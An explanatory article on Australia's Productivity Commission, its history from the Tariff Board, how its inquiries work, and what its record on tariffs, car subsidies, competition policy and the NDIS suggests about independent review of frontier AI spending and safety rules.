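# Independent productivity review bodies and frontier AI policy

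## What an independent productivity review body is

A productivity review body is a permanent public agency that publishes advice on how government policies affect the whole economy. Ministers do not control its findings. The best-known example is Australia's Productivity Commission (the Commission), which has held inquiries into subjects as varied as car tariffs, gambling and nursing homes. Its commissioners take evidence in public and make recommendations to the government, which is free to ignore them.

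Governments now have to decide how much public money to put into artificial intelligence and what safety duties to place on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Some of these decisions are expensive, and some involve a small chance of enormous harm. Can an adviser improve a decision it has no power to block? If this worked for tariffs, would it also work for frontier AI?

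### The features that define it

The Australian Parliament established the Commission through the *Productivity Commission Act 1998*, so a minister who dislikes its findings would have to go back to Parliament to close it. The Governor-General, acting on the government's advice, appoints a Chair and between four and eleven other commissioners for terms of up to five years. Gary Banks and Bill Carmichael point out in *Domestic transparency in Australia's economic and trade reforms* (2007) that fixed terms protect members from dismissal over unpopular advice. Both had a stake in the matter, since Banks chaired the Commission at the time and Carmichael had chaired one of its predecessors. The protection is also limited because the government decides whether to renew a member's term.

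When the Treasurer sends the Commission a subject for inquiry, anyone can read the written instruction (the terms of reference), the submissions and usually a draft report. The Treasurer must table the final report in both houses of Parliament within 25 sitting days, which can take several months because Parliament does not sit every week. This requirement applies only to inquiries. If a minister instead asks the Commission for advice, the minister decides whether to publish it.

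Besides holding inquiries, the Productivity Commission benchmarks government services, handles complaints about unfair advantages for government-owned businesses, and researches subjects of its own choosing. So its staff can study AI at any time, but only a minister can order a full inquiry into it.

An independent productivity review body takes an economy-wide view. John Crawford, the former senior public servant whose 1973 report shaped the modern body, explained why in a passage that Banks and Carmichael quote. The people who gain from a tariff or subsidy tend to be few and well organised, while the people who pay for it are many and mostly silent, so Parliament needs someone to tell it what the organised interests leave out. The same reasoning largely applies to AI subsidies. A data-centre developer knows exactly what a tax break is worth, while most of the taxpayers funding it have never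 heard of it. Safety rules create a similar imbalance, since a handful of developers bear the cost of complying, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster is spread so widely that nobody notices it.

The law partly defines the economy-wide interest. In the 1998 Act, the Australian Parliament listed ten matters to which commissioners must have regard, beginning with higher productivity and living standards. One is the need "to reduce regulation of industry" where this fits the government's social and economic goals. As of 2015, the list did not include public safety or national security, although the minister can add matters in writing. "Have regard to" is a weak duty, and the list also includes the interests of the community. Still, when commissioners weigh an AI safety rule, the Act explicitly requires them to consider the need to reduce regulation, but not the need to prevent disasters.

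Last, the body can give advice but cannot enforce it. Banks and Carmichael write that government "could tell it what to do but not what to say". They give several reasons why advice might matter anyway. Interest groups have to make their case where rivals and analysts can challenge it. Draft reports expose the commissioners' mistakes, and some final reports have differed a good deal from the drafts. Ministers can see who will object before they commit to a decision. These reasons are plausible, but they don't prove that the advice has an effect. The two chairmen admit that the Commission's influence is hard to establish, since governments have many advisers and years can pass between a report and a decision.

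### From the Tariff Board to the Productivity Commission

Earlier versions of the body had a power that today's Commission lacks: they could make a minister wait.

Australia's Productivity Commission traces back to the *Tariff Board Act 1921*, which became law on 15 December 1921. The Act created a board of three, chaired by a customs official, for two years. The minister had to send the Board any proposal for new or changed import duties, or for bounties (payments to producers), and could not act until it reported. Parliament made the Board permanent in 1924. For most of its life it favoured protection, and the economist Sloan (2015) finds it remarkable that the Commission descends from a body she describes as handing out tailor-made tariffs. That changed in the mid-1960s under a new chairman, Alf Rattigan. His staff began to publish effective rates of assistance, which measure the help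 an industry gets on what it sells after subtracting the extra it pays for inputs because of other industries' tariffs. These figures showed that governments could not protect everyone, as they had been promising to do.

Gough Whitlam's government replaced the Board with the Industries Assistance Commission. Sources date its creation a year apart because the Australian Parliament's *Industries Assistance Commission Act 1973* (1973) became law on 11 December 1973 and the new body opened on 1 January 1974, the date given in Smith's *Industries Assistance Commission*. Parliament kept the waiting rule and applied it to import duties, import restrictions and most long-running financial help to an industry. But if the minister had set a deadline and the commissioners overran it by thirty days, the minister could go ahead without them, so they could not block a decision by delaying indefinitely.

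The body declined in the mid-1980s. In 1983 it came under the minister responsible for manufacturing, and the next year the Australian Parliament's *Industries Assistance Commission Amendment Act 1984* (1984) removed its power to open its own inquiries into old tariffs and subsidies. It had never used that power, but Banks and Carmichael think the threat of it had given weight to requests for work. John Button, the minister responsible, later recalled that the body's chairman had complained of having too little to do and suggested an inquiry into transport or mining. The transport minister rejected the transport inquiry, and the resources minister said the mining industry did not want one. Inquiries dwindled until 1987, when the government moved the body to the Treasurer, who is not responsible for any single industry.

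The Industry Commission took over in March 1990 under the Australian Parliament's *Industry Commission Act 1989* (1990), which received assent on 17 January that year. The Act again kept the waiting rule, with exemptions for trade agreements, taxes other than import duties, and anything the government put to Parliament as a bill. John Howard's government later carried out an election promise to merge the Commission with two other economic advisers, the Bureau of Industry Economics and the Economic Planning Advisory Commission (Senate Economics Legislation Committee, 1997). In *Addendum to the Report*, Murray (1997) dissented for the Australian Democrats, a minor party, arguing that governments need a diversity of economic opinion and that the merger would reduce it.

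The Productivity Commission's Act dates from 16 April 1998. The Australian Parliament's *Productivity Commission (Repeals, Transitional and Consequential Amendments) Act 1998* (1998), a companion statute of the same day, repealed the Industry Commission's 1989 Act. The new law has no counterpart to the waiting rule, and Parliament had not restored the rule in the version in force from January 2024. Under the 1989 Act, a program of cash grants to AI firms running for more than two years would generally have had to wait for a report, unless the government legislated for it. A tax break would not have had to wait. Today a minister can announce either one without consulting the Commission.

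Commentators disagree about how much of the body's success came from its design. Quiggin (2023), another economist, argues that its history follows that of neoliberalism, which he says rose from the early 1970s, became the dominant ideology and then faded to near-irrelevance. He sees the lack of controversy over its recent productivity recommendations as a sign of that decline. Banks and Carmichael, writing sixteen years earlier, thought the body's best vindication was that governments of both major parties kept renewing and widening its mandate. Both views could be right, because a government may willingly renew an adviser that no longer causes it trouble. If Quiggin is right, though, a reviewer of AI policy with a similar statute would not have the Commission's influence unless the government was already somewhat inclined to listen.

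### How it differs from other checking bodies

Most rich democracies have several other kinds of official oversight body, which differ in when they act and what they can do.

| Body | When it acts | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity review body | Usually before a decision, at a minister's request | Effects on the whole economy | Publish findings and recommendations |
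| Regulatory oversight body | Shortly before a decision on a new rule | The department's impact analysis, the document setting out options, costs and benefits | Comment on its quality and, in some systems, fail it |
| Budget office or fiscal council | Before or during the budget | Costs to the public purse, forecasts, debt | Publish estimates |
| Auditor | After the money has gone out | Whether departments spent it lawfully and well | Inspect records and report to parliament |
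| Royal commission | Usually after a scandal or failure | Whatever the government names in its terms | Compel evidence, recommend, then dissolve |

Each of the alternatives leaves a gap for frontier AI. A regulatory oversight body reviews analysis that a department has already written, often after the minister has decided. A budget office counts the government's own money, so its figures barely reflect a safety rule that costs developers billions but the Treasury nothing, or an accident that the rule prevents. Auditors can find that a subsidy achieved nothing, but only after the government has paid it.

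Royal commissions have the same timing problem, and a good report may be of little use after a catastrophe. In August 2026 South Australia's government tried a variation, launching a royal commission into AI to cover jobs, safety, regulation and public services, according to *South Australia launches AI royal commission amid caution* (Mitchell, 2026). Its broad remit looks more like that of a Productivity Commission inquiry than a search for the causes of one failure. The main difference from the Productivity Commission is that a royal commission's staff disperse when it reports, so the next inquiry has to start from nothing.

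Parliamentary committees also give advice, but their members are politicians and they are often set up for a single topic. Australia's federal committee on AI finished in November 2026 with more than 40 recommendations, including a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

### The ideas a reviewer works with

The basic tool is cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a policy's benefits and costs to society, in money, compared with what would happen without it. Analysts usually reduce amounts that fall in later years by a discount rate, because people value a dollar now more than a dollar in ten years. The net value of a policy is the sum over all years of (B − C) / (1 + r)^t, where B is benefits, C is costs, r is the discount rate and t is the number of years ahead. Most of the argument is about what would happen without the policy,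 which nobody can observe.

That comparison matters most for industrial policy, which is government support to build up a chosen industry, such as grants, tax breaks, equity stakes or cheap land and power. If a company would have built its data centre in the same place without a subsidy, the subsidy did not produce the resulting jobs and investment.

Safety rules are hard to assess for a different reason. Many address tail risks, which are very large losses with a small or unknown probability, and small changes in the assumed probability can outweigh everything else in the calculation. In an invented example, a rule costs $100 million and is certain to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 1,000, the rule saves $1 billion on average, ten times its cost. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it saves $10 million, a tenth of its cost. Estimating compliance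 costs more carefully would not show which probability is right.

Deep uncertainty is worse still, because experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. The Commission's law makes some allowance for expert disagreement. When an inquiry report relies on formal economic modelling, the commissioners must use at least two models if they can, and otherwise appoint an independent panel to comment on the one they have. But a second model helps little with a tail risk if both models leave out the disaster.

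### Spending, rules and haste

Two kinds of AI decision are relevant here: spending to attract AI companies or build a domestic AI industry, and rules to make AI safe. They need different evidence. A reviewer of a subsidy asks what the firm would have done without it, and can learn from past subsidies. For a safety rule, the reviewer may have to judge how much it reduces the chance of something that has never happened.

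In both cases a government can act too soon. It can sign a twenty-year power deal before anyone has asked whether the company needed it, or write duties to fit current models that turn out not to cover the next year's. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) treats AI-specific regulation as a last resort, partly out of concern about poorly targeted rules.

Haste can also spoil a sound policy. In 1973 the Australian government cut tariffs by 25 per cent without warning, based on a secret internal report. Banks and Carmichael, who wanted lower tariffs, think the cut set their cause back. Under pressure from the industries that stood to lose most, the government restricted imports to shield them. More than thirty years later, those industries were still the exceptions in a low-tariff country. Banks and Carmichael had strong reasons to favour open inquiries,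 but the sequence of events fits their argument.

The opposite danger is acting too late, which an open inquiry makes more likely. Most open inquiries take nine to twelve months. The Commission received the Treasurer's request for the data and digital inquiry on 13 December 2024 and delivered its final report on 10 December 2025. A year is long enough for new AI models to replace the ones the inquiry set out to study. Delaying a subsidy may mean losing an investment, a limited loss that sometimes turns out to be for the best, while delaying a safety rule may allow harm that no later rule can undo. Early rules also carry risk, since a bad one can hold back useful products for years before anybody repeals it.

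Banks and Carmichael concede that the Commission's way of working is "not a good fit with the secrecy and rapidity" of trade negotiations. Deals with AI companies also tend to be secret and rapid, and decisions about a dangerous new model may be too. For trade, they suggested bringing the Commission in twice, when the government first considers an agreement and again just before it signs, provided there is enough time on each occasion to consult people outside government and test the analysis.

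## How a Productivity Commission inquiry works

An inquiry takes most of a year because the Commission usually consults the public twice, first to gather evidence and again after publishing a draft. The Treasurer decides whether to start an inquiry, and the government decides what to do with the report. The dates below come from the data and digital technology inquiry, which included the Commission's advice on AI regulation.

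| Stage | Who controls it | Data and digital inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Referral and terms of reference | Treasurer | Received 13 December 2024 |
| First call for ideas | Commission | Closed 15 January 2025 |
| Interim report (a published draft) | Commission, though the Treasurer can require one | 5 August 2025 |
| Submissions on the draft | Anyone who wants to write | Due 15 September 2025 |
| Public hearings | Commission, though the Treasurer can require them | The terms did not require any |
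| Final report | Commission | 10 December 2025 |
| Public release | Government | 19 December 2025 |
| Tabling in Parliament | Treasurer | Within 25 sitting days of receipt |
| Response | Government | No legal deadline |

### The Treasurer asks the question

A minister who expects an unwelcome answer can choose not to request an inquiry. Such failures are hard to spot because there is no report to examine.

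The government can also send the question elsewhere. In *Institutions to promote pro-productivity policies*, a paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), Banks (2015) noted that one-off reviews had multiplied, even on industry and competition policy, the Commission's core business. Some of these reviews were very good. But in a 2007 speech the Productivity Commission warned that taskforces with short deadlines struggled to consult properly and often recommended another review. It also warned that if the department responsible for the policy supplied the staff, the department's views could prevail. The Commission was talking about its competitors, but its point about staffing seems right.

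Once the government decides to hold an inquiry, Treasury officials lead the drafting of the terms of reference and consultation on them. Others sometimes have input. For example, in *Productivity commission work programme 1998*, then Treasurer Peter Costello promised to ask the states and territories for comments on the terms of an inquiry into gambling.

Narrow terms of reference can decide much of what an inquiry concludes. In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, sent the Commission a single set of terms for five inquiries, each meant to find "priority reforms" that would raise productivity. He asked for figures on the benefits where possible, such as the long-run effect on GDP, but also allowed other outcomes, such as living standards. The terms mention geopolitical risk and emissions targets, but neither AI nor safety. They were broad enough for the commissioners to take up AI,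 but a team told to look for productivity gains will tend to see a safety rule as something that might reduce them.

### Submissions, the draft and hearings

The first call for ideas closed in the middle of Australia's summer holidays, about a month after the request arrived. The main consultation, on the interim report, came later and lasted six weeks. The Productivity Commission received more than 700 submissions and then had twelve weeks to read them and finish the inquiry. Two commissioners and eleven research staff did this work, and AI was one of their subjects, along with copyright, data access, privacy and company reporting. They used AI tools for general research and note-taking.

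Participation is voluntary, so the people with the most at stake are the most likely to make submissions. The interim report asked whether Australia should create a copyright exception for text and data mining, which would let AI developers copy works for analysis without permission. Copyright Agency, which represents rights holders, publicised the question and the deadline in *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025). Such publicity is legitimate, but it makes the number of submissions on one side of a question a poor guide to public opinion. AI companies and their customers also took part, and the commissioners drew examples of AI at work from Microsoft, Adobe, Salesforce, a large bank, universities and a nurses' college. Nobody can make a submission as the victim of an AI disaster that hasn't happened, so the commissioners have to consider the interests of potential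 victims without being prompted.

Publishing submissions helps test their claims a little, since rivals can read and answer them. Hearings let commissioners test claims in person. According to the Productivity Commission's *What is a public hearing?*, anyone may attend, and registered speakers usually get 10 to 60 minutes.

The law may not guarantee hearings and draft reports. Banks describes them as obligations, but Hawker Britton (2017), a lobbying firm, summarises the Act as giving the Treasurer the power to require them, which suggests that they are otherwise optional. In the list of stages in the Productivity Commission's *Public inquiries and studies requested by government*, hearings also depend on the reference.

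An inquiry can skip the draft report when time is short. The Productivity Commission's *How to make best use of an inquiry report* says that inquiries always include a draft. Yet the timetable in the Commission's *Business reporting requirements*, for an inquiry due to finish by February 2027, has no interim report. The Commission's *Call for submissions* (2026) gave people three weeks to respond, from 9 to 30 September. An urgent inquiry into AI could also save months by skipping the draft, but the commissioners would then learn of their mistakes only after giving the government their final advice.

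### From final report to government reply

The commissioners delivered the data and digital report three days before the deadline. The government released it nine days later along with the other four, which together contained 47 recommendations according to the Productivity Commission's *Five pillars of productivity inquiries* (2025). The release was quick, but it came six days before Christmas, which is not a good time to start a public debate.

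The government did not have to table the reports in Parliament before publishing them. One of the other four, the Productivity Commission's *Creating a more dynamic and resilient economy* (2025), came out on the same day but reached Parliament only on 29 January 2026. A less willing government could have withheld the reports until the tabling deadline. Only sitting days count towards that deadline, so an election campaign delays it. Banks thinks the run-up to an election is the worst time for a report to appear but the best time to start an inquiry, since the report will then arrive early in the next government's term.

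The Act doesn't require ministers to reply. By convention they do, but they choose the form. In *Productivity Package*, a fact sheet for the 2026 budget, the Australian Government said it was making progress on 13 of the 17 reform areas from the five inquiries, and on most of the near-term recommendations addressed to it. This is hard to check, because the fact sheet doesn't list the 13 areas, and "progress" could mean anything from a new law to a working group. A reply to each recommendation would have shown which ones ministers rejected and why.

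Banks says ministers can also waste a good report by ruling out recommendations before considering them, or by picking only the popular parts of a package designed to work as a whole.

### What the Commission can do unasked

Besides holding the inquiries that ministers refer to it, the Commission must by law report every year on productivity, industry assistance and regulation. Its annual Trade and Assistance Review estimates how much help the government gives to Australian industries. So the Commission can add up grants to AI companies even if no minister asked it to review them, though by then the government may already have signed the contracts.

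The Commission's own research has covered inequality, ageing and rising protectionism. Banks, its chairman until 2012, explains that it took care to consult on topics and to publish findings rather than formal recommendations. It was cautious largely to avoid being abolished, which he thinks would soon happen to a body that commented on any policy it liked.

The Productivity Commission can also contribute to somebody else's inquiry. In February 2026 it sent *Productivity in Australia* (2026), which drew on work it had already done, to a parliamentary committee, and it published the paper a week later. It could do the same when a department consults on AI rules, which would take far less time than a full inquiry.

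In The Point's *I want to see the Productivity Commission abolished* (2026), the economist Richard Denniss accuses the Commission of going quiet when powerful interests are involved, despite this freedom. His main example is fossil fuel subsidies, which he says it has never noticed. Denniss is a long-standing opponent of the Commission and "never" is a strong word, but commissioners do have an incentive to stay quiet, because they rely on the government for their budget, their next inquiry and their reappointment.

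### The economy-wide duty and the people who carry it out

Section 8 of the 1998 Act sets out the general policy guidelines, which list the matters commissioners must consider. Sloan notes that the government had to accept some "strange provisions" elsewhere in the Act to get it through the Senate, but that the Act's core features survived.

Besides productivity and lighter regulation, the guidelines cover jobs, regional development, ecologically sustainable industry, Australia's international commitments, and help for people and firms adjusting to economic change. Commissioners must also consider the interests of everyone their proposals are likely to affect. In practice, they have to weigh a subsidy's benefits to the industry that gets it against its effects on taxpayers and on other firms competing for the same workers and electricity.

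Commissioners have much room to interpret these guidelines. The Act's phrase is about reducing "regulation of industry", but the Productivity Commission's guide to its own work describes one of its aims as reducing "unnecessary" regulation. On the guide's softer reading, a safety rule that is worth its cost isn't a target. Commissioners still have to decide whether it is, and the guidelines don't include a method for doing so.

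The government can remove a commissioner before the end of a term only in circumstances set out in law, a protection Banks compares to that of judges. Commissioners must also disclose conflicts of interest. Stephen King, one of the two commissioners on the data and digital inquiry, declared that he was leading a separate review of the government's data-sharing law and worked part-time at Monash University.

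None of this stops a government from appointing its friends. Banks suggests that increasingly political appointments contributed to the end of a similar body in the state of Victoria. That body also had no statute of its own, which made it easy to abolish.

### How advice might work without power

Banks's case for such a body starts with how government is organised. Most countries have separate ministries for industries such as farming, transport and manufacturing, and each tends to become its industry's sponsor. The finance ministry takes a wider view, but other ministers may not consult it, and it is usually busy with the budget. So even a well-meaning cabinet may not hear how a policy harms people outside the industry it helps.

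An inquiry can supply that information, and Banks argues that estimates of large gains from reform have helped build public support for it. This works best when the costs are easy to count, as with a cash grant to a data-centre company, and less well for a safety rule against rare disasters.

Inquiries can also give ministers political cover. A minister may want to end a subsidy but fear opposition from the companies that receive it. A public report gives the minister independent advice to cite.

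An inquiry also gives the people who pay for a policy a date, a place and a set of questions to answer. Publicity is important, and the OECD's *Pro‑Productivity Institutions* highlights how such bodies can reach the general public through consultation, advocacy and social media. But the payers who turn up are often already well organised. A state treasurer with a department of economists can use a hearing much more easily than a taxpayer who is losing twenty dollars a year.

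Finally, an inquiry opens claims to public criticism, including the commissioners' own. The data and digital inquiry offers some evidence that this matters. In its interim report, the Productivity Commission proposed an alternative way for businesses to comply with privacy law. The final report replaced this with a general duty to handle personal information fairly, with the existing principles eventually to be phased out. The Commission's advice to treat AI-specific rules as a last resort did not change. The submissions may not have caused the change on privacy, but publishing a draft allowed people outside the Commission to see it.

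The OECD's other comparison, *Pro-productivity institutions at work*, found that countries use different set-ups, so not every feature of the Australian model is essential.

### Do governments ask only when they like the answer?

If the government chooses the questions, it can choose those where it expects to agree with the answer. The Productivity Commission says that governments have accepted more of its recommendations than they have rejected, but this could also happen if ministers referred only the reforms they already wanted. Acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence of the Commission's influence.

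Banks defends the government's control over referrals. He argues that ministers who request an inquiry are under some obligation to listen to its findings, and that the public will take it more seriously. Public concern can also prompt a referral, as it did for the 1998 gambling inquiry, and governments sometimes appoint a review mainly to put off a decision.

Ministers can use a Commission inquiry as political cover for a policy that goes beyond its advice, as happened in the long dispute over Australia's goods and services tax (GST). The federal government collects the tax and shares the revenue among the states. In 2018 it changed the formula in favour of Western Australia. As Denniss recounts in The Point, a senior minister said the plan had been put together "on the basis of" a Commission inquiry, yet the changes went further and cost far more than the Commission had recommended.

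The same 2018 law required the Commission to review the new arrangements by the end of 2026, so ministers could not avoid the question this time. The Productivity Commission's *Interim report* (2026) appeared on 14 August. Within two weeks, before public hearings had begun, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was insisting that Western Australia would keep its share for as long as he was in office, as Grattan (2026) reported in *Pragmatism holds Albanese to bad GST carve up*. Grattan found the Commission's case for scrapping the deal compelling.

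The hearings went ahead anyway. *GST revolt continues with treasurer's 'privilege' claim* (The Queenslander, 2026) reports that New South Wales's treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, argued at the hearings that a powerhouse economy should not need a privileged place in the federation. Albanese had also attacked the Commission, and even Denniss thought the attack unfair. In a speech that September, *Growing trust and trusting growth*, the Commission's chair, Wood (2026), called on governments and commentators to be honest about trade-offs and to stop denigrating institutions.

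The objection is right about political cover, which is useful only to a minister who already wants to act. But an inquiry can also expose costs and give opponents a platform, even when the government would rather it didn't, as Albanese found. Neither changed his mind, so the remaining hope is that a later government will take up the advice. The Commission and Banks both say this has happened with other rejected proposals. Waiting for a change of government may be tolerable when the issue is how to divide tax revenue, but it is much riskier with a safety rule for frontier AI, because the accident the rule is meant to prevent could happen first.

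## What the Commission's advice changed, and what it got wrong

People who argue about the Commission's record usually reach for one of four cases: tariffs, support for car makers, National Competition Policy or the National Disability Insurance Scheme. Governments took well over a decade to act on most of its tariff advice. They legislated its disability scheme within about two years, and the scheme now costs far more than the Commission forecast. (All sums here are in Australian dollars.)

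### Tariffs

The Commission tracks government help for an industry with the effective rate of assistance, which Alf Rattigan's staff began to publish at the Tariff Board. The calculation starts from value added, which is what a firm earns from sales minus what it pays other firms for materials:

effective rate = (value added with assistance − value added without it) / value added without it

Suppose a shirt sells for $100 on the world market and contains $60 of cloth, so value added is $40. A 25 per cent tariff on imported shirts lets the local maker charge $125. A 10 per cent tariff on cloth raises its cloth bill to $66. Value added rises from $40 to $59, so the effective rate is 19/40, or 47.5 per cent, almost double the tariff on shirts.

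An industry can also have a negative rate. Tariffs don't protect builders, but they raise the price of builders' materials. In 2017–18 this left the construction industry about $209 million worse off, even after counting grants and tax breaks, according to the Productivity Commission's *Trade and Assistance Review 2017-18*.

The same review traces the effective rate for manufacturing back to 1970–71. A speech by the Productivity Commission fills in the middle years.

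| Period | Effective rate for manufacturing |
|---|---|
| 1970–71 | about 35% |
| Mid-1980s | almost 25% |
| Early 2000s | under 5% |
| 2012–13 | 2.7% |
| 2017–18 | 1.5% |

The Commission changed its methods several times over these years, so small differences mean little, but the overall fall is far too large to be explained by those changes. In 1984–85 the effective rate was far above the average in some industries, at 140 per cent for cars and car parts and 157 per cent for textiles, clothing and footwear.

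Those two industries had gained much of their protection after the secret tariff cut of 1973. Millmow (2023), in *How a secret plan 50 years ago changed Australia's economy forever*, recounts how Prime Minister Gough Whitlam gave a six-person committee led by Rattigan three weeks to settle its details. The committee met in an obscure part of Canberra to avoid discovery, and the Treasury knew nothing about it. Whitlam mainly wanted cheaper imports to bring down inflation. At 7 pm on 18 July, he announced that every tariff would fall by a quarter at midnight.

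The cut probably did less damage than its critics claimed. *Tariff cut nonsense lives on* (2011) equates its effect on imports with a 4 or 5 per cent rise in the Australian dollar, at a time when the dollar rose by more than 20 per cent. Whitlam had promised displaced workers their old average wage until they found suitable work. Fifteen months later, Millmow notes, fewer than 6,000 people had claimed it. But a recession had arrived by then, and the tariff cut was easy to blame. Anderson's *Trade protectionism in Australia* (2020) records that governments reimposed import quotas on the most protected goods. IndustrySearch's *Australian Manufacturing* describes a massive increase in protection for cars and clothing in the late 1970s and early 1980s, while average protection for other manufacturers was falling.

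In 2007 Banks thought the secret tariff cut had caused the quotas, but about fifteen years later he had changed his mind. In *Remarks for the Whitlam Era book launch*, he calls the view that the cut caused a lasting return to protection "hard to sustain" and blames the next government, led by Malcolm Fraser, for giving in to powerful industries. He also calls the cut the largest single reduction in tariffs in Australia's history and doubts that it could have got through the textbook process of open inquiry, an awkward admission from a champion of that process.

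The later cuts were slower, and ministers announced them in advance. In May 1988 Bob Hawke's government set out to lower most tariffs to 10 or 15 per cent by 1992, and in 1991 it extended the program, aiming for 5 per cent by 1996. Cars and clothing had longer timetables. Firms had years to adjust and less room to argue for exemptions.

The best evidence that the Commission's predecessors helped bring this about concerns farmers. In the 1970s and 1980s these bodies largely paid for ORANI, a computer model of the whole Australian economy that could estimate how a tariff on one industry affected all the others. A study commissioned by the National Farmers' Federation used ORANI to estimate that protecting manufacturers had reduced real farm incomes by 17 per cent. As Anderson tells it, the farmers then used that number very effectively to press for lower tariffs. A public body had helped one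 group that was paying for protection find out how much it was losing, and that group was already organised enough to act. Even so, Anderson thinks economists' work was only a small part of what moved governments.

The Commission now wants to abolish the remaining "nuisance tariffs", which are so low that they raise little money. The Productivity Commission's *Trade and Assistance Review 2024-25* (2026) estimated that businesses spent between $1.4 billion and $4.1 billion on the paperwork for tariff discounts and exemptions, while the tariffs raised $1.9 billion. The government removed 457 of these tariffs in July 2024 and has committed to removing another 497. Ministers seem to have followed the advice closely, but they had little to lose, because few firms still depended on the tariffs. Meanwhile, grants and tax breaks for particular industries have been growing.

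### Car industry support

Car makers were already leaving Australia when the Commission reviewed support for the industry. The tariff on imported cars had fallen from 45 per cent in the 1980s to 5 per cent in 2010, and the remaining manufacturers also received direct subsidies. Ford and Holden had decided to stop making cars in Australia by the time the interim report came out, according to SBS's *Car production in Australia below par*. Toyota was still trying to cut the cost of building each car by $3,800, but by the end of the inquiry it had decided to stop too.

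The commissioners had to adapt their advice to Australia's car manufacturing industry, which was shutting down as they wrote. They proposed that the government repeal its main subsidy, the Automotive Transformation Scheme, at the end of 2017 and let two smaller programs lapse without replacing them (CarAdvice, *Productivity Commission paints bleak picture for automotive manufacturing industry workers*). The Treasurer received the report on 31 March 2014 and tabled it on 26 August, the last day allowed (Park 2014, *Inquiry formalises call for end to Australia's car industry*).

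The effective rate of assistance for cars and parts fell from 11.8 per cent in 2012–13 to 3.6 per cent in 2017–18. This is almost no evidence that the inquiry had an effect, because tariff cuts made in 2010 and a shrinking industry would have lowered assistance anyway.

It is also hard to blame the inquiry for the closures. Ford and Holden had already made their decisions, so it can't have caused them unless the companies expected the inquiry and took it as a sign that subsidies would end. It might have influenced Toyota. A more plausible charge is that the Commission's predecessors had spent decades urging governments to lower car tariffs, and that lower tariffs left small Australian plants competing with much larger ones overseas. If so, the advice that mattered was several decades old, and the 2014 report mostly dealt with what was left of the industry.

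The industry's lobby group complained instead that the Commission "again runs the same argument it always runs" (Carsales, *FCAI slams Productivity Commission position paper*, 2014). A predictable argument can still be correct, but predictability makes it easier for ministers to request only the inquiries whose answers they want.

### National Competition Policy

In 1995 the federal and state governments agreed to open protected parts of the economy, such as electricity, gas and rail freight, to more competition. The plan, known as National Competition Policy, came from a separate committee chaired by Fred Hilmer. The Industry Commission, the Productivity Commission's predecessor, forecast that the reforms would eventually raise GDP by 5.5 per cent, or about $23 billion a year.

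Ten years later the Productivity Commission reviewed the results and estimated that changes in productivity and prices in the main infrastructure industries during the 1990s had raised GDP by 2.5 per cent, or $20 billion (Australian Treasury 2005). As a share of GDP, this is less than half the forecast. The two dollar figures are close because the economy had grown in the meantime.

The forecast may not have been twice as high as it should have been, because it covered a wider set of reforms than the review, which looked only at infrastructure. The 2.5 per cent may therefore leave out some real gains. But the review also counted all the changes in the infrastructure industries, and competition policy was only one of the causes. Telephone calls, for example, would have become cheaper in the 1990s whatever governments did. The same organisation produced both numbers, and neither measures what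 the policy alone achieved.

Critics question the Commission's claim in the 1990s that reform was producing a surge in productivity. Quiggin (2023), in *The Productivity Commission Review*, notes that output per hour of work across the economy has grown by only 1.6 per cent a year since 1990, compared with 2.4 per cent in the 1960s and 1970s. He considers the surge either a statistical illusion or a blip. Pearls and Irritations' *Reforming the productivity commission* adds that the surge lasted only five years.

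These figures are a fair reply to anyone who promised permanently faster growth, but they are less useful for judging competition policy because its claimed gain is too small to stand out. Raising GDP by an extra 2.5 per cent over ten years adds about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, which is about a third of the size of the fall from 2.4 to 1.6 per cent. Quiggin attributes most of the slowdown to the shift from making goods to providing services, so competition policy could have worked as the Commission says even though growth fell overall.

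The Commission played a supporting role. Hilmer's committee designed the policy, and the federal government paid the states to carry it out. The Commission's forecast gave the two levels of government an expected gain to argue over, but the payments probably did more to keep the states compliant.

### The National Disability Insurance Scheme

The Commission had far more influence on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for individual support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The Commission proposed the scheme in 2011, and Julia Gillard's government legislated it based on its recommendations, with the opposition's support.

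| Forecast or result | People | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's 2011 estimate | 411,000 | $13.6 billion |
| Commission's 2017 estimate, first full year | 475,000 | $22 billion |
| Commission's 2017 estimate for 2024–25 | | $30.6 billion |
| Actual, most recent figures | more than 770,000 | $46.3 billion |

The cost in the last row is for 2024–25 and comes from the economics website CAINZ. The number of people comes from Grattan Institute's *Saving the NDIS* (2026).

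Comparing the first and last rows overstates the Commission's error. The Centre for Independent Studies (2015), a think tank, pointed out that the 2011 figures left out rising wages, prices and population. Grattan Institute notes that the Commission expected 490,000 people once population growth was included. The Productivity Commission's *National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) Costs Study* argues that the 2017 estimate was broadly consistent with the 2011 one after adjusting for wages, population and participants who had turned 65.

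The Commission's forecasts were still much too low on fairer comparisons. After allowing for population growth, the scheme has at least 57 per cent more people than the Commission expected. It also cost about 50 per cent more in 2024–25 than the Commission forecast in 2017, when the scheme was already operating and the Commission had real participants to study.

Most of the gap seems to come from the number of people, which is 62 per cent higher than in the 2017 forecast. The cost per person rose by roughly 30 per cent, from about $46,000 in the forecast for the first full year to about $60,000 in the latest figures, although the latest headcount is more recent than the cost. Some of that rise is ordinary wage and price growth over several years.

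The Commission underestimated how many people would join the NDIS because it started from those already using disability services. Its main assumptions were that about 25 per cent more people would receive services than before, and that the average cost per person would be about 40 per cent higher (Australian Treasury 2019). The Commission treated the NDIS as a larger and more generous version of the old system, and took too little account of how the new scheme would affect everything around it.

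The NDIS gave the states a reason to close their own services and let the new scheme take over. Stephen Duckett, a health economist, gives this explanation in The Nightly's *Why free market approach to NDIS design is responsible for huge blowout*. States often withdrew services when the NDIS began, so many people could get help only by joining it. The states had a financial motive too, because the federal government now pays most of the bill. Grattan Institute also finds that other disability services shrank as the NDIS grew.

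Although the states closed the services, predicting how governments would behave was part of the Commission's job, because the scheme depended on several of them sharing the costs. The agency that runs the scheme also got its forecast wrong. In May 2021, only four years ahead, it put the cost of support in 2024–25 at $31.9 billion (NDIA 2021). The actual cost was $46.3 billion.

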